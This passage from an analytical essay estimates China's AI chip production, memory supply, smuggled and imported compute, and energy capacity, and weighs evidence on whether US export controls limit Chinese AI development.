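HBM comes in stacks of memory dies. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before US controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce HBM in quantity. The next table shows how Epoch AI expects Huawei to obtain memory for about 1.5 million chips in 2026. The last column is calculated from the chips' rated speeds.

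| Chip | Source of memory | Number of chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, more widely available memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate of 0.5% for 2026 includes only the third row. Adding the 950PR, whose slower memory Huawei could also buy in China, raises the share to about 2%. But the 950PR is less useful for some work because its memory bandwidth is only 1.6 TB per second. Huawei therefore designed it mainly for processing prompts, which needs more arithmetic and less bandwidth than generating answers.

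The stockpile should run out in 2026, so later production will depend more on CXMT. For chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI splits the gap with Nvidia into two factors. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces almost 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028, its lead in HBM should fall to about 11 times and its lead in computing power per gigabyte should rise to about 9 times, for a total gap of about 100 times. As China makes more memory, its chips' lower speed will account for more of the gap.

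Processor dies are also difficult to make. At SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fewer than half of the dies made on its 7 nm process worked, compared with 90% at TSMC, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Huawei has also relied on foreign dies. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million for it in 2023 and 2024.

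The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm², while the 910C has two of about 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller to improve yield. McGuire sees the new chip's lower performance as a sign that Chinese factories are struggling. Both could be right, since a company with poor yields has good reason to choose smaller dies.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about processors, estimating that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. For example, 20 million dies would be enough for 10 million Ascend 950s, or about 5 million H100 equivalents. That would be 22% of Nvidia's expected output in 2026. But SMIC would have to stop making other advanced chips, including those for phones, and Huawei would need far more memory than it can get.

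### Will Chinese production catch up?

Geopolitechs cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei was building three chip factories, which together could produce more than SMIC did on comparable lines. SMIC also planned to double its 7 nm capacity. These plans depend on getting enough manufacturing equipment and improving yields quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise 60% in 2026, from $7.5 billion to $12 billion.

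Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which China has 18 times as much HBM production capacity as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make chips equal to 12 to 18 million H100s a year. That would be only 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

Huawei confirmed the present shortage in September 2026, when it said it could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware and Peddie (2026), *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, expects the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand only in 2029, and possibly later in China, according to World Journal's *華為： AI晶片供需平衡 恐要等到2029年*. Huawei has little reason to invent a shortage that limits its sales. But chips are scarce everywhere, so the controls can't be the only cause of China's shortage.

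### Imports, rented chips and smuggling

Chinese developers also use foreign chips, some of them smuggled. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power and three quarters of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The range is wide because illegal trade is hard to measure. One indirect sign of smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

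Huawei could also use smuggled memory to make more of its own chips. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese suppliers, its 2028 output would rise from about 1% to 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

Legal imports could make a larger difference. McGuire estimated that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in a year until at least 2028. They would equal more than three times Huawei's expected output for 2026. But few chips arrived after the US government decided to allow H200 sales. ServerNews reports that these sales made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its second quarter, after the Chinese government had begun to push companies towards Chinese chips. IFP had expected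 Chinese companies to want large numbers of H200s, but its prediction that China would keep promoting its own chips whatever the US did has held up better.

Rented chips were another legal source of computing power when McGuire wrote in December 2025. The November 2026 rule now restricts them, but it is too early to know how much supply the rule will remove.

### Can China's electricity make up for weaker chips?

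A country with plenty of electricity can tolerate inefficient chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy, and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. China added 434 GW of wind and solar capacity in 2025, according to the company blog NineTwoThree, although such plants produce much less on average than their rated capacity.

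The energy penalty is large at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's Ascend 910B and 910C chips provide 81,000 H100 equivalents and that its computing equipment uses 170 MW. That is 2.1 kW per H100 equivalent, about 2.6 times the figure of roughly 0.8 kW for a rack of Nvidia's GB200s.

The extra electricity costs little compared with the equipment. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100 equivalent. At $0.08 per kWh, powering each H100 equivalent for four years would cost about $5,900, not counting cooling, so free electricity would reduce the total cost by only about 7%.

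China can also supply far more power than its chips can use, so it can make up for their inefficiency with more electricity, though not for their short supply. At Horinger's present efficiency, all the chips Huawei is expected to produce in 2026 would need just under 2 GW. At the efficiency Epoch AI expects from a new Horinger building full of Ascend 950DTs, they would need about 3 GW. Matching Nvidia's entire output for 2026 would take roughly 50 to 80 GW. The wind and solar plants China added in 2025 alone would produce about 70 GW if they ran at a sixth of their capacity on average.

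Electricity could matter more later. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong forum post, thinks China could overtake the United States in computing power after 2030. By then, China might have its own advanced chipmaking machines, while American companies might struggle to get enough power. Both would have to happen on a large scale because the gap in chip production is so wide.

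### One large training run or a country's total computing?

A chip shortage limits a country's total computing power more than it limits a single training run, because a developer can concentrate scarce chips in one place. If all of Horinger's chips trained one model for 90 days at 30% utilisation, the rate in Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE run, they would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the training compute of the 405-billion-parameter example. The controls have therefore not stopped China from building enough capacity for runs that would have been among the largest a few years ago.

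Keeping up with the largest American sites is much harder. Horinger has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI describes as the world's largest AI data centre. That implies Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, more than Huawei is expected to make in all of 2026. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre in August 2024 had 80,000 H100 equivalents, a level Horinger reached two years later. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 141,000 in early 2028, about three years after the largest data centre passed that number.

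The gap in production implies a similar delay. If developers in both countries put the same share of new chips into their largest runs, Nvidia's 25-fold lead over Huawei equals two years of growth at fivefold a year. A 100-fold lead would equal almost three years. Imported and smuggled chips shorten the delay, and concentrating more chips on one run could shorten it further.

However, a cluster the size of Colossus 2 would take more than 40% of China's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts that total at roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100 equivalents, using the same H100-based measure as Epoch AI. Many companies share these chips and also need them for experiments and for serving customers. Blablová and Rahman calculated that the Ascends Huawei planned to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year. They thought this was probably not enough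 to create leading models, because the chips would be spread over dozens of developers, much of their time would go to running finished models, and utilisation in large clusters had been poor.

The country's total computing power therefore matters for everything around the largest training run: testing new ideas, generating data for reinforcement learning and serving users. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025. The two figures for China differ partly because the first is based on where chips are and the second on who owns them.

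China's position is somewhat better for generating text. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output with Chinese HBM, measured by memory bandwidth, to be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with about 0.5% and 1% when measured by arithmetic speed.

### Do the controls work?

*Whack-a-Chip* argues that better software can make up for weaker hardware, and calls performance thresholds "deeply flawed". Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that Tencent reportedly trained on H20s with 16-bit arithmetic and sharded data parallelism.

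Even if Tencent did use H20s for the whole run, American developers can use all of these techniques on faster chips. Better software reduces the computing needed to train a given model, so it weakens a policy meant to keep China from ever training such a model. But a rival with the same software and more chips still has an advantage.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that smuggling undermines enforcement, that developers increasingly improve models through efficiency as well as computing power, and that countries benefit from using AI widely as well as from having the best model. It cites DeepSeek's strong, cheap models, though DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s rather than Chinese chips. The argument about wide use applies best to small models, because serving large models to many users takes a great deal of computing power,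 and that is where China's shortage is greatest.

Chatham House would keep chip controls and add limits on training compute, restrictions on access to finished models and checks on cloud customers, so that anyone who got around one measure would still face the others.

The controls may also have encouraged the competition they were meant to hold back. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links them to faster Chinese chip production and argues that scarcity probably led to many of Chinese developers' efficiency improvements. The timing is consistent with this, but China already wanted its own chip industry, so it is hard to tell how much the controls contributed.

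IFP, McGuire and ChinaTalk think the controls still work. IFP estimates that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales could reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and the use of 4-bit arithmetic. These estimates strongly suggest that supply matters, but much of the effect comes from controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM rather than from the performance thresholds. Without those other controls, Chinese factories could make more slow chips despite the thresholds.

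Supporters of the controls also disagree about what to limit. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, proposed in December 2025 to cap China's total AI computing power at 10% of American capacity. ChinaTalk favors limiting the most powerful chips and describes Moolenaar's later bill, the SCALE Act, as closer to that approach. The bill would allow exports of chips up to 10% more powerful than the best ones China can make at scale.

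Each proposal depends on a quantity that is hard to establish. By Epoch AI's count of where chips have gone since 2022, China already has about 14% as much computing power as the United States, more than Moolenaar's cap would allow. The SCALE Act's limit would depend on which Chinese chip regulators used to set it. If they used the Ascend 910C, the limit would be a TPP of about 13,000, more than five times the H20's. If they excluded the 910C because TSMC made many of its dies, and used the Ascend 950 instead, the limit would be about 8,800. Two chips just below that lower limit would match the peak throughput of an H200, so the bill would restrain total computing power only if something else limited the number of chips.
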